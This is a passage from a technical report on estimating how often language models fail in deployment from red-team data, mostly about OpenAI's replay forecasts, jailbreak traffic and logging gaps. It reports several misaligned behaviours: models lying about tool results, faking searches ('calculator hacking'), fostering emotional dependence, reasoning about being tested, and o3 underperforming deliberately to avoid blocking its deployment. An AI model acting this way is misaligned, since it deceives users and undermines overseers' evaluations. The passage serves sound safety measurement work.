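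The right value of L is hard to know because the covered data give only a minimum, and the outcome may change faster where there are no data. In another test, on measurements of yeast proteins, L = 2 was consistent with the fitted model in every trial with 2,000 samples but in only 10.6% of trials with 10,000. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend asking how smooth the outcome would have to be for a conclusion to hold, and judging whether that is plausible.

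The table applies these ideas to the running example. It assumes that the model has a 0.5% chance of failing on each borderline request and that, of the covered prompts, borderline requests are the closest to ordinary use.

| Assumption about the failure rate in ordinary use | Failures per 100,000 inputs, all traffic |
|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 8.2 to 98,988 |
| At most 1 percentage point above the rate for borderline requests | 8.2 to 1,493 |
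| No higher than the rate for borderline requests | 8.2 to 503 |

Allowing a change of one percentage point makes the range 98.5% narrower than in the worst case, but its upper end is still about 180 times its lower end. Smoothness alone can't bring the upper end below 503, because the limit for an ordinary prompt is always at least 0.5%, the lowest failure rate among the covered groups. To go lower, the tester would have to add prompts that the model almost always handles correctly, such as ordinary ones.

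The last row assumes monotonicity, another option that Khan and colleagues discuss. Here that means the failure rate doesn't fall as requests become riskier. This seems more plausible than a particular value of L, but the estimate of 0.5% still rests on five failures. If the true rate for borderline requests were 1.16%, the top of its confidence interval, the range would extend to about 1,160.

Smoothness is especially doubtful for language models because prompts with nearly the same meaning can have very different failure rates, as Angell and colleagues found when they rewrote prompts. A distance based on meaning would need a very large L, so the range would be almost as wide as in the worst case. Khan and colleagues also warn that most points in a space with very many dimensions, such as that of a long embedding, may be far apart, which loosens the limits. They prove that, for the hardest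 cases, the mean squared error of the estimated limits falls no faster than n^(−2/(d+2)), where n is the number of samples and d the number of features. Halving this error takes about 11 times as much data with five features and 2^193 times as much with a 384-number embedding.

### Why long conversations are worse

In a conversation, every user message is another chance for the red-team set and traffic to differ. Chen and colleagues start from the fact that the weight of a whole sequence is the product of the weights of its steps:

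w = r_1 · r_2 · … · r_T

For a conversation with T user messages, r_t is the probability that a user would send message t, given everything before it, divided by the probability that a red-teamer would. The product of r_1 through r_T needs no extra factors for the model's replies if the same model with the same settings wrote them in both sources.

The average of w² over red-team conversations, called the second moment, measures how unequal the weights are. If the message weights are independent and each has a second moment of 2, the conversation's second moment doubles with every turn and reaches 2^10, or 1,024, after ten. With full overlap the average weight is 1, so the effective sample size is roughly the number of conversations divided by the second moment. Ten thousand single-message conversations would then be equivalent to about 5,000 equally weighted ones, and 10,000 ten-turn conversations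 to about 10.

This would happen if, for example, users never sent half of the red team's messages at each turn and sent each of the others twice as often as the red team did. Only one ten-turn red-team conversation in 1,024 would then consist entirely of messages that users send. That conversation would have a weight of 1,024, and the others would have a weight of zero.

Gaps in coverage also compound over the turns of a conversation. If the red team covers 95% of what users do at each turn, and the turns are independent, it covers about 60% of ten-turn conversations and 36% of twenty-turn ones. Chen and colleagues prove that a gap at a single step leaves some conversations uncovered. Their proof does not support their stronger claim that such a gap makes the two distributions mutually singular, which would mean that they have essentially no conversations in common. In the example above,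 most ten-turn conversations are still covered.

Real messages depend on what came before, so the second moment may grow faster or slower than this. A tester can limit its growth by weighting only the latest message or the last few turns. The correction then assumes that, given those messages, the failure rate doesn't depend on earlier ones. An attack that builds over many messages could easily violate this assumption. Multiplying the bounds for each turn doesn't give tight bounds for a whole conversation, and Chen and colleagues list bounds for whole sequences as an open problem.

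### When attackers change the traffic

The corrected estimate reflects traffic at the time the log was collected. Chen and colleagues note that users may behave differently after a language model is deployed and may send prompts absent from earlier logs. Attackers have a particular reason to change their prompts, since they can look for ones that work and share them.

In the running example, borderline and direct harmful requests contribute 5.2 failures per 100,000 inputs. If J is the number of jailbreaks per 100,000 inputs and the model fails on 30% of them, the covered total is

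5.2 + 0.3 × J

J is now 10, so jailbreaks contribute 3 failures. If their number rises tenfold, they contribute 30 and the total rises from 8.2 to 35.2, even though the model hasn't changed. Jailbreaks overtake borderline requests as the largest source of failures once J passes about 17. These numbers are invented and show only how sensitive the estimate is to the mix of traffic.

Attackers may also switch to more effective prompts. In the earlier variation, the model failed on 90% of the jailbreaks with nonsense endings, which had a weight of zero because no user sent them. If someone published those endings and all jailbreak users adopted them, the jailbreak contribution would rise from 1.5 to 9 per 100,000, even with the same number of jailbreaks. If the number of jailbreaks also rose tenfold, the contribution would reach 90 per 100,000 and make up most of the estimate.

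Testers can publish the failure rate for each group of prompts, such as jailbreaks, alongside the total. If a new traffic log contains a different share of jailbreaks, anyone can then update the total without repeating the red-team test. A new kind of jailbreak still needs new red-team prompts, because the old failure rate may not apply to it.

### Evidence of what is possible

Some researchers use red teaming only to find out what a model can do. Those who count failures usually report the attack success rate, the share of attack goals that a grader judges the attack to have achieved. In the Microsoft paper *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine when these rates can support comparisons between systems or attacks. They treat each rate as an estimate for a particular threat model, which specifies what counts as success, the distribution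 of the attackers' goals, and the conditions of the attack. The distribution of goals generally differs from that of production traffic.

The number of attempts also affects the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of its goals and another on 31%. The first was allowed 392 responses per goal, and the second was allowed one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts. In their own experiment, harmful requests without a jailbreak succeeded on 83% of 160 goals when a Llama 2 model answered each request 50 times. An earlier study that used the same model and requests, but one response per request and a different grader, reported 31%.

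Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to using red teaming as an "existence proof", which shows that a harmful behaviour can occur but doesn't measure how often it does. Their argument is about comparing attack success rates, not estimating how often harmful behaviour occurs in deployment, but it also makes it harder to treat a success rate as such an estimate.

There is a strong case for treating red-team results only as evidence that a failure is possible. A reproducible failure shows that the model can produce a harmful output, while a finite test without failures can't show that it never will. For rare harms, one failure can also be much stronger evidence about the harm rate than a test with none. Kaur compares a rate of one in 100,000 with a rate half as high. A single failure in 520 prompts provides about 266 times as much evidence about which rate is right as no failures in 520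 prompts. Attackers also choose their prompts and can keep trying, and a low average rate is little reassurance if one success could cause a catastrophe. Weighting by past traffic gives an unpublished attack a weight of zero, however dangerous it is, and that weight can change as soon as someone shares the attack.

People who need to know how often a model fails reply that almost any model will fail if someone tries long enough, so showing that failure is possible doesn't help much in choosing between models. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer in 1% of attempts and another in 0.1%. An attacker has a 98% chance of at least one success after about 390 attempts on the first and about 3,900 on the second. Showing only that both can fail would miss this tenfold difference. Kaur makes the related point that a red-team procedure with a 90% success rate against both safe and unsafe models provides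 no evidence about which kind the tester has.

A developer also has to decide whether to release a model and what to fix first. Kaur's decision rule compares the expected loss from releasing an unsafe model with that from delaying a safe one. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the odds that the model is unsafe must be no higher than 1 to 100 for release. The rule doesn't require an estimate of the deployment failure rate, but the developer has to decide what harm rate counts as unsafe. Frequency also matters when deciding what to fix first, since the running example's five borderline failures add more to the corrected rate than its 1,500 successful jailbreaks.

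The reply is convincing for failures that users encounter without trying to break the model, because the mix of their requests doesn't depend on which attacks work. The case for possibility is stronger for deliberate attacks, since a past traffic share may be a poor predictor of what attackers will do next. In the running example, a tester could report 5.2 failures per 100,000 inputs for borderline and direct harmful requests. The tester could then give the 30% jailbreak failure rate separately, with totals for several possible values of J.

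## OpenAI's difficult prompts and replayed ChatGPT conversations as forecasts

Checking a corrected failure rate requires knowing the real production rate, which usually only the developer knows. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI could make this check. They compared two ways of forecasting how often GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model that OpenAI released in March 2026, would misbehave in ChatGPT. One converts the model's failure rate on difficult prompts into a production rate. The other has the model answer a random sample of recent user messages and needs no conversion.

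### A line for each harm category

OpenAI's difficult prompts, which it calls Challenging Prompts, come from production conversations in which earlier models gave bad replies. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), error rates on them do not represent average production traffic.

Correction is easier with these prompts than with invented prompts and no production logs. Real users sent OpenAI's prompts, so each one has some probability of appearing in production traffic, and none has a red-team vendor's formatting. OpenAI also knows how often its earlier models failed in production.

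The sample is still biased, because OpenAI chose the prompts for their outcomes on older models, and no published rule gives a conversation's chance of selection. Williams and colleagues therefore don't estimate weights. For each harm category, they fit a straight line to logarithms:

log q = α log x + β

Here x is the share of difficult prompts on which a model fails, and q is the model's failure rate in production. Least squares fits α and β to three points, one each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Putting GPT-5.4's x into the equation gives the forecast.

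If α were 1, the production rate would be a fixed multiple of the difficult-prompt rate. Stratification makes the same assumption when it multiplies a category's failure rate by a constant share of traffic. Recalculating the lines from the published rates gives slopes between about 0.1 and 0.8 for six categories, −0.6 for violent wrongdoing and about −1 for sexual content. These slopes determine the forecasts, but they are weak evidence of the true relationship because three points can give almost any slope. Because the slope for sexual content is negative, a model that fails more often on the difficult prompts in that category gets a lower forecast for production.

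Dividing the failure rate on difficult prompts by a fixed number would not have predicted the production rate either. GPT-5 failed on 11.7% of the difficult hate prompts and in 11.4 of every 100,000 production replies, a ratio of about 1,000. For GPT-5.2 the rates were 2.1% and 17.8 per 100,000, a ratio of about 120. Using GPT-5's ratio for GPT-5.2 would have made the estimate almost nine times too low.

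One possible reason is that developers work on the failures they already know about. In a 2026 post about models that reason about oversight, OpenAI notes that developers turn misbehaviour caught in deployment into evaluations, then try to improve on them. A model could get much better on those prompts and only slightly better on the rest of its traffic.

The scores also change between reports. In March, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 failed on 16.3% of the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but in the GPT-5.5 card in April it reported 1.0%. OpenAI explains that scores for older models come from their latest versions and that the evaluations vary somewhat. A tester who uses such a line has to score every model on the same version of the test, because mixing the two reports would change x by a factor of 16.

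### Replaying recent conversations

For the other forecast, Williams and colleagues drew user messages uniformly at random from GPT-5.2's ChatGPT traffic. They cut each conversation off right after the chosen message to get a conversation prefix. GPT-5.4 then wrote the next reply, and a grader checked it for each type of failure. The forecast is the share of replies that failed.

The prefixes are a random sample of traffic, so they need no weights, but the method assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. X → Y denotes replies by model X to prefixes from model Y's traffic, so the GPT-5.4 forecast is the failure rate in 5.4 → 5.2.

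The method regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement.

Replay builds on a study that Williams, Raymond and Carroll published in December 2025. OpenAI says the study could predict whether failure rates would rise greatly, even though it reproduced production conditions imperfectly. The study also reported two deceptive behaviours in GPT-5.1: asking for unnecessary confirmation and using a calculator tool to avoid citations.

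The 2026 study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All were from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and the study excluded several kinds of traffic. It tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, and nine mostly concern misaligned behaviour, such as inventing facts or lying about what a tool returned. The difficult prompts cover only nine of the harmful-content categories.

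GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies with the same instructions before and after release. A grader that is consistently too strict or too lenient would therefore distort the forecast and the measured rate in roughly the same way. This makes the comparison fairer, but both numbers could still be wrong as measures of harm.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026. After GPT-5.4's release, it made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The team did not look at the production results until the next day. The final replay forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the outcomes, but not entirely before the release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

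### Which way the rates moved

Williams and colleagues first tested whether each method could predict if a failure would become more or less common. For the difficult prompts, they compared the old and new models' scores directly, without using the line. Across three releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, failure rates in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases within the nine shared categories. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts in 7.

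Three of the difficult prompts' six misses are ties on extremism. No model failed any extremism prompt, so the scores didn't predict a direction of change, and the study counts a tie as wrong. Excluding extremism, replay predicted the direction correctly for 9 of 10 large changes, compared with 7 of 10 for the difficult prompts.

If small changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. Without extremism, replay was right in 17 of 24 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. Extremism, where the difficult prompts no longer produced any failures, therefore accounts for three of the four cases in replay's lead.

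### How close the forecasts were

The table gives the GPT-5.4 forecasts for the nine shared categories, as failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2's production rate | Forecast from the line | Forecast from replay | GPT-5.4's production rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
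| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Replay was closer than the line in six of the nine categories. For the formal test, the authors scored each forecast p against the observed failure rate r with the negative log-likelihood per reply:

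loss = −[r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p)]

This loss is lowest when p equals r. They took the difference between the two methods' losses in each category and averaged the differences. If the methods were equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign, which gives 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations of signs. In 24 of these, the average favours replay at least as strongly as the observed average does, so the p-value is 24/512, or 0.047.

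This result is weaker than it looks because the authors changed the analysis after seeing the outcomes. With the April forecasts, replay had at first been more accurate than the line in eight categories (p = 0.006). The authors then found an error in how they had calculated the line forecasts. Fixing it made the line more accurate and gave the final figures, which they say should not count as confirmatory. The forecasts from 6 March, made before replay was improved, had given p = 0.13.

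Extremism shows what happens to the line when a test stops producing failures. The three older models all had zero failures, and zero has no logarithm. The study therefore replaces K failures in N prompts with

(K + ½)/(N + 1)

which statisticians call Jeffreys smoothing. When K is zero, the result depends only on the number of prompts. The line for extremism can therefore reflect how many prompts each model received but not how the models behaved. If every model had received the same number, the slope would be undetermined, and a natural forecast would be the geometric mean of the earlier production rates, about 0.6 per 100,000. The line gave 0.1. The actual rate of 4.6 was about 46 times as high.

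Replaying conversations gave a forecast of 1.3 per 100,000, which was too low by a factor of 3.5. If the replay used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the forecast was based on about two failures. The 95% confidence interval for a count of two is roughly 0.1 to 3.6 per 100,000. The actual rate was above that range, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the error. The replay forecast was much closer than the line's, but it was too uncertain for OpenAI to tell from it how large the increase would be.

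The line's forecast for non-violent wrongdoing was 16 times too low for a similar reason. GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt in that category, so its smoothed rate again depended on the number of prompts. With a slope of about 0.8, doubling the number of prompts without finding a failure would have lowered the forecast by 43%. These two categories and sexual content, where the line sloped downwards, account for about 97% of replay's total advantage in the test.

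OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 failed on 7.5% of the extremism prompts, while three earlier models failed on none. The earlier models' zero failure rates give no basis for converting 7.5% into a production rate.

### Assuming that nothing changes

A forecaster could also ignore the new model and assume it will fail as often as the previous one. Williams and colleagues expected replay to beat this forecast across all 20 categories, but it did not. Replay had the lower loss in 11 categories and a slightly higher average loss, with p = 0.66.

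A few common failures largely determine that average, because the loss depends on the number of failures as well as on the ratio between forecast and outcome. GPT-5.4 invented facts in 322.3 replies per 100,000. Replay predicted 127.2, which was further off than GPT-5.2's rate of 267.7, and this category counted about 73 times as much against replay as extremism did in its favour. Replay almost made up for that error on lying about tools, where it predicted 198.2 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 206.8, compared with only 65.0 for GPT-5.2.

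A copying mistake had earlier made replay look better. The April registration gave GPT-5.2's rate for invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7. With the wrong number, replay won in 12 categories and had a lower average loss. Correcting it removed replay's overall advantage.

Replay did better where rates changed a lot. It was more accurate than the no-change forecast, which reuses the previous rate, in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. But this split favours replay. The no-change forecast's error is exactly the size of the change, so selecting categories with large changes selects those where it was badly wrong. Nobody knows before release which categories these will be.

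In the three large changes where replay was the less accurate forecast, it predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.2's level, but the rate rose. One of these changes was in emotional reliance, in which the model encourages harmful dependence on itself. GPT-5.2's rate was 12.6 per 100,000, replay forecast 10.6 for the new model, and the actual rate was 32.1.

The overall accuracy figures can also give too favourable an impression. Across the three releases, replay forecasts and production rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of that correlation arises because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the no-change forecast. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives replay a median multiplicative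 error (the larger of forecast/actual and actual/forecast) of 1.5x. The median for the no-change forecast of GPT-5.4 was also about 1.5x.

The no-change forecast also had a lower average loss than the line, and it was closer in five of the nine shared categories. This is discouraging for anyone correcting a red-team rate, because OpenAI had difficult prompts from real users and three earlier models with known production rates, and the corrected figures were still less accurate overall than a forecast that used no information about the new model.

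OpenAI had also published replay estimates when it released GPT-5.4, using the earlier version of the method. The estimates were lower than GPT-5.2's rates in 8 of the 11 categories of harmful content and sensitive conversations, and OpenAI took them to suggest that very significant increases were unlikely. The later study found increases in eight of the categories, and the published estimates had the correct direction of change in only four. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 also changed between the two reports. Still, the rate for hate more than doubled and the rate for emotional reliance rose to about two and a half times its earlier level, so the early estimates were not a reliable warning of large increases.

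### Separating the sources of error

A replay forecast can be wrong because users send different messages to the new model, or because the model behaves differently in the replay than in production. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own production traffic. With r standing for a failure rate, the two ratios multiply to give the whole error:

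forecast / actual = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(production)]

The first ratio compares old prefixes with new ones while keeping the model and the replay software the same, so it measures the change in traffic. The second ratio keeps the traffic the same and compares replay with production, so it would be 1, apart from sampling error, if the replay reproduced production perfectly. Errors in opposite directions can partly or fully cancel. For example, if old prefixes halve the rate and the replay software doubles it, the forecast is correct.

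The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay and production. If the replay had reproduced production perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5x.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search. The replay forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A forecast of no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been too low by a factor of only about three. Since old prefixes caused an error of at most about 2.5x, the replay conditions must have made the behaviour at least eight times rarer than in production.

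OpenAI's researchers suspect that such errors arose mainly because they ran the model through different software from the software that serves ChatGPT. They say they have fixed this, but the study doesn't include new forecasts to show how much the fix helped. In April, OpenAI still described the method as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased.

In the weighting identity, the change in traffic alters p(x), and the difference in replay conditions alters f(x). Better weights could correct for the change in p(x) but not the change in f(x). Red-team testing can also measure the wrong f(x) if the model under test lacks the tools, system prompt or settings that customers will have.

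The small error from old prefixes is also specific to replay. Both sets of prefixes came from users of the same product a few months apart, so they were much more alike than red-team prompts and user prompts are. Williams and colleagues warn that the small error is not evidence that replay would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

Agents that use many tools are harder to replay, because files and websites may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. For coding agents, OpenAI used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 agent sessions by its employees. The simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses, along with read-only access to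 network services.

A third model judged realism by trying to pick the real continuation from a pair, one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information and 49.5% when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the simulations became more realistic, but only by the standard of one judge, a version of GPT-5.4. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions and reported that the misalignment rates were just about within the error bars of the real rates.

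### How much traffic changes from week to week

Failure rates also vary while the same model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, rates varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model's deployment to the next. The largest differences, those above the 75th percentile, were between models.

Some of the weekly variation is probably noise. GPT-5's 200,000 conversations cover about 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week if they are spread evenly. At GPT-5's average rates, a week would contain about five harassment failures and fewer than one self-harm failure. Going from one failure to two would double the measured rate even if the underlying rate stayed the same.

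OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so the variation can't all come from users. It still suggests drawing prefixes from the most recent traffic. Its own forecasts used a longer period, which covers more kinds of conversation and is less sensitive to seasonal changes, but it now thinks recent data might have worked better. A tester estimating traffic shares for a red-team correction faces the same choice, because a short recent log may match next month's traffic better but contains fewer rare requests.

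### Prompts that look like tests

Replayed prompts are also much harder to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues' detector labelled nearly every transcript from traditional tests as a test, but only 5.1% of replayed transcripts and 5.4% of production transcripts. GPT-5.2 produced all the transcripts, and separate copies of it acted as the detector. Most of the clues in the traditional tests were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Many of the production transcripts mislabelled as tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

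A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while answering, so the paper also examines GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model stated that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment-test transcripts, depending on the group, compared with 0.018% of production transcripts. Metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario itself, occurred in 62% to 76% of alignment-test transcripts and 0.12% of production transcripts. On all three measures, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate.

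This may violate the covariate shift condition, because a test-like prompt may have a different failure rate from a user's prompt in the same category. Suppose a model fails on 2% of a category's requests when they look real and on 0.5% when they look like tests. A red-team set of test-like prompts would give a rate of 0.5%, so even after weighting by the correct traffic share, the estimate would be a quarter of the true value.

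Test-like prompts could make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. OpenAI tested whether a model deliberately does badly after learning that a high score would prevent its deployment. Between a late stage of capability training and release, the share of samples in which o3 reasoned about oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the share with misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another test, which gave the model a reason to falsify records, both rates fell sharply. These changes don't show that one caused the other, but OpenAI also cites evidence that awareness of being tested affected how often o3 misbehaved.

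The models' awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain the line's poor forecasts, since the difficult prompts came from real users. OpenAI says many of its own evaluations come from production traffic and don't have this problem. Such awareness remains a serious concern for red-team sets made of invented scenarios.

Replayed conversations can still contain clues that they are tests. According to one reply in a forum discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, tool errors and other unexpected events can make a model mention evaluation in both real and replayed conversations. If the replay software produces more of these errors than production does, they could also change the model's behaviour.

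### Failures too rare to replay

Replay measures how often a failure occurs by counting it, so it gives little information about failures that rarely appear in the sample. OpenAI reports that the practical limit for replay in its experiments was about one failure in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain one failure on average. Reducing the standard error to 20% of the rate would take about 25 failures, or five million replies.

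For GPT-5.4, OpenAI searched about 700,000 production conversations for types of misaligned behaviour it wasn't already tracking, and found none. It concluded that no new type occurred more often than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. A type that common would appear 20 times on average in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. Even if there were up to 10 such types, the total chance of missing any of them would be below 5%.

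This conclusion assumes that the automated search finds every type that appears at least 10 times. The evidence for that is one earlier case, in which the search found calculator hacking in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, the model with which it was new. The search might miss a subtler failure even if it occurred more often.

The skewed sampling that Williams and colleagues propose would help with rarer failures. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million replies, and 90% of cases are in the riskiest 1% of traffic. A random sample of one million prefixes would contain 0.1 cases on average. If the tester took half the sample from the riskiest 1%, it would contain about 4.5 cases, each with a design weight of 1/50. The sample would almost certainly miss the other 10% of cases, which are spread over the remaining 99% of traffic, so the estimate would usually leave them out.

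A red-team set could show which kinds of conversation to sample more heavily. It wouldn't have to match the mix of real traffic, because the weights would come from the tester's own sampling rule. But if a failure depends on a new tool or ability that old conversations never trigger, oversampling those conversations won't reveal it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend separate tests for such risks.

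## What privacy rules leave in the logs

A developer that samples its own traffic knows the selection probabilities, but it can sample only the conversations that its rules let it use. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also excluded Temporary Chats, which don't appear in a user's history, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's employees, its coding agent Codex, and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. They left out conversations with file attachments because the study's software couldn't process them. They warn that their production rates best represent this filtered traffic.

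The forecasts and the production rates came from the same slice of traffic, so the forecasts' accuracy is evidence only about visible traffic. A red-team correction has the same limit because its weights come from comparing the red-team set with a log. Even a perfect correction gives the failure rate only for the traffic that the log represents.

If a share v of traffic is visible, and the model fails at rate r_v there and r_h in the hidden remainder, the overall rate is

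v · r_v + (1 − v) · r_h

Suppose 70% of traffic is visible and the correction gives the exact failure rate for that traffic, 8 per 100,000. If the hidden 30% fails five times as often, at 40 per 100,000, the overall rate is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 40 = 17.6 per 100,000. If it fails half as often, the overall rate is 6.8. A larger sample of visible conversations can't show which of these rates is correct. With no assumption about the hidden traffic, the overall rate could be anywhere from 5.6 per 100,000 to just over 30%.

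Traffic left out of the logs probably differs from the traffic kept in them. People may choose a Temporary Chat for subjects they don't want on record. API requests often carry another company's system prompt, which can change the model's chance of failure on the same user message, and an attached file may contain instructions the user didn't write. But office work in an Enterprise account may seldom involve anything harmful. The corrected rate could therefore be too high or too low, so a tester should say which users and products it covers.

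### Consent, retention and deletion

Which of a user's conversations are available can depend on when the user changed a setting. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out keeps only new conversations out of training. Anthropic (2025) likewise applied its training choice to new or resumed chats. OpenAI also used its training setting to select conversations for its replay study. If people opt out just before they ask about something sensitive, the log contains their earlier, ordinary conversations but not the sensitive ones.

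Deletion can also skew the logs. Anthropic removes deleted chats from its storage within 30 days. OpenAI does too, unless it has already de-identified them or must keep them for security or legal reasons. A sample drawn months later will underrepresent the kinds of chats users tend to delete.

If a user who has opted out rates a reply, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic stores rated conversations for up to five years. Users have more reason to rate a bad reply than an ordinary one. Suppose opted-out users have a million conversations, of which 100 are failures (10 per 100,000), and they rate 20% of the failures and 1% of everything else. The rated conversations then contain 20 failures among 10,019, or about 200 per 100,000, which is 20 times the true rate. Adding these conversations to a random sample makes the sample less representative.

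A company may also hold conversations that it doesn't use to improve its models. OpenAI may keep a copy of a Temporary Chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, but it doesn't use the chat to improve its models. By default, it doesn't use content from business workspaces or the API to improve them either.

Some API traffic never enters the logs. OpenAI normally keeps logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days, but approved customers can have their prompts and responses left out. Under one option, Zero Data Retention, OpenAI doesn't keep the content after processing a request. Customers who want OpenAI to store their data in Japan, India, the United Kingdom and several other countries must use this or another option that keeps their content out of the logs. The API logs may therefore contain too little traffic from those places, and too few prompts in their languages.

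Companies often keep suspicious content longer than ordinary content. Anthropic retains inputs and outputs that violate its usage policy for up to two years. Suppose a service deletes ordinary conversations after 30 days and flagged ones after two years, and its classifier flags one in 10,000. Flagged conversations will make up about 0.24% of the stored log, 24 times their 0.01% share of traffic. The tester can fix this by sampling only from the last 30 days.

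Nothing similar works for a log that contains only flagged content, because the classifier's misses are absent. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Anthropic's tool for studying groups of conversations, measured such misses. A separate model rated a group of conversations about unrestricted role play on sensitive themes as concerning, but the company's safety classifiers flagged only 31% of them.

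Retention rules can also differ between models. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) has required 30-day retention for its Mythos-class models, the company's most capable, even for customers who otherwise have zero retention. A log from one of these models can therefore include organisations missing from an older model's log, and the mix of prompts may seem to change even if every customer behaves as before. Anthropic says the retention is meant to detect misuse across many requests. By default, none of its employees can read the retained conversations, so the policy doesn't imply that testers may replay them.

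OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look for patterns across a customer's requests and report only the type and severity of a suspected risk. Counts of these reports might help estimate how common some kinds of misuse are, but OpenAI can't check a random sample of the unflagged requests to find out how many cases the checks missed.

### Prompts, counts or a single result

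The form in which a developer shares information about its logs determines which corrections a tester can make.

| What the tester receives | Possible correction | Main thing the tester can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prompts | Density ratios, a classifier, any choice of strata, or replay | Traffic outside the log |
| Counts by category | Stratification by those categories | Whether users' prompts are as difficult as red-team prompts in the same category |
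| One corrected failure rate | Whatever the developer has done internally | Overlap, the choice of features and the stability of the weights |

Less detailed data may cover more users. OpenAI (2026) says in its privacy policy that it may aggregate or de-identify personal data and use it to analyse how people use its services and to conduct research. That might allow counts by topic for some of the traffic that the replay study left out. A tester can use such counts to correct for a different mix of topics in that traffic, but still has to assume that each topic has the same failure rate there as in the replayed traffic.

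Clio illustrates how conversations can be turned into category counts. A language model first summarises each conversation by answering a question, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. Software converts the summaries to embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters. Another model writes a title and description for each cluster. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information.

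In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers use this system, now called Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic (2026), groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote the questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the categories and percentages. The samples came from individual users' plans. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that the coding conversations came from users who had agreed to model improvement, but it mentions no such condition for ordinary Claude.ai chats.

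A tester could use the same method for stratification by having Claude answer a multiple-choice question about the kind of request in each logged conversation and each red-team prompt, so that the same rule sorts both sources. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, because two runs of the open-ended clustering on the same data produce different clusters. It also advises against treating those clusters as precise measurements of harm. Their descriptions tend to emphasise the most concerning conversations, and Claude will name a problem even when nothing went wrong if the question requires one.

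Small sorting errors matter for rare categories. In a test with 19,476 artificial conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found that Clio recovered the correct broad topic 94% of the time. That is good accuracy for topics such as coding or writing, but mistakenly putting one in 10,000 ordinary conversations in the jailbreak category would double the measured share of jailbreaks in the running example.

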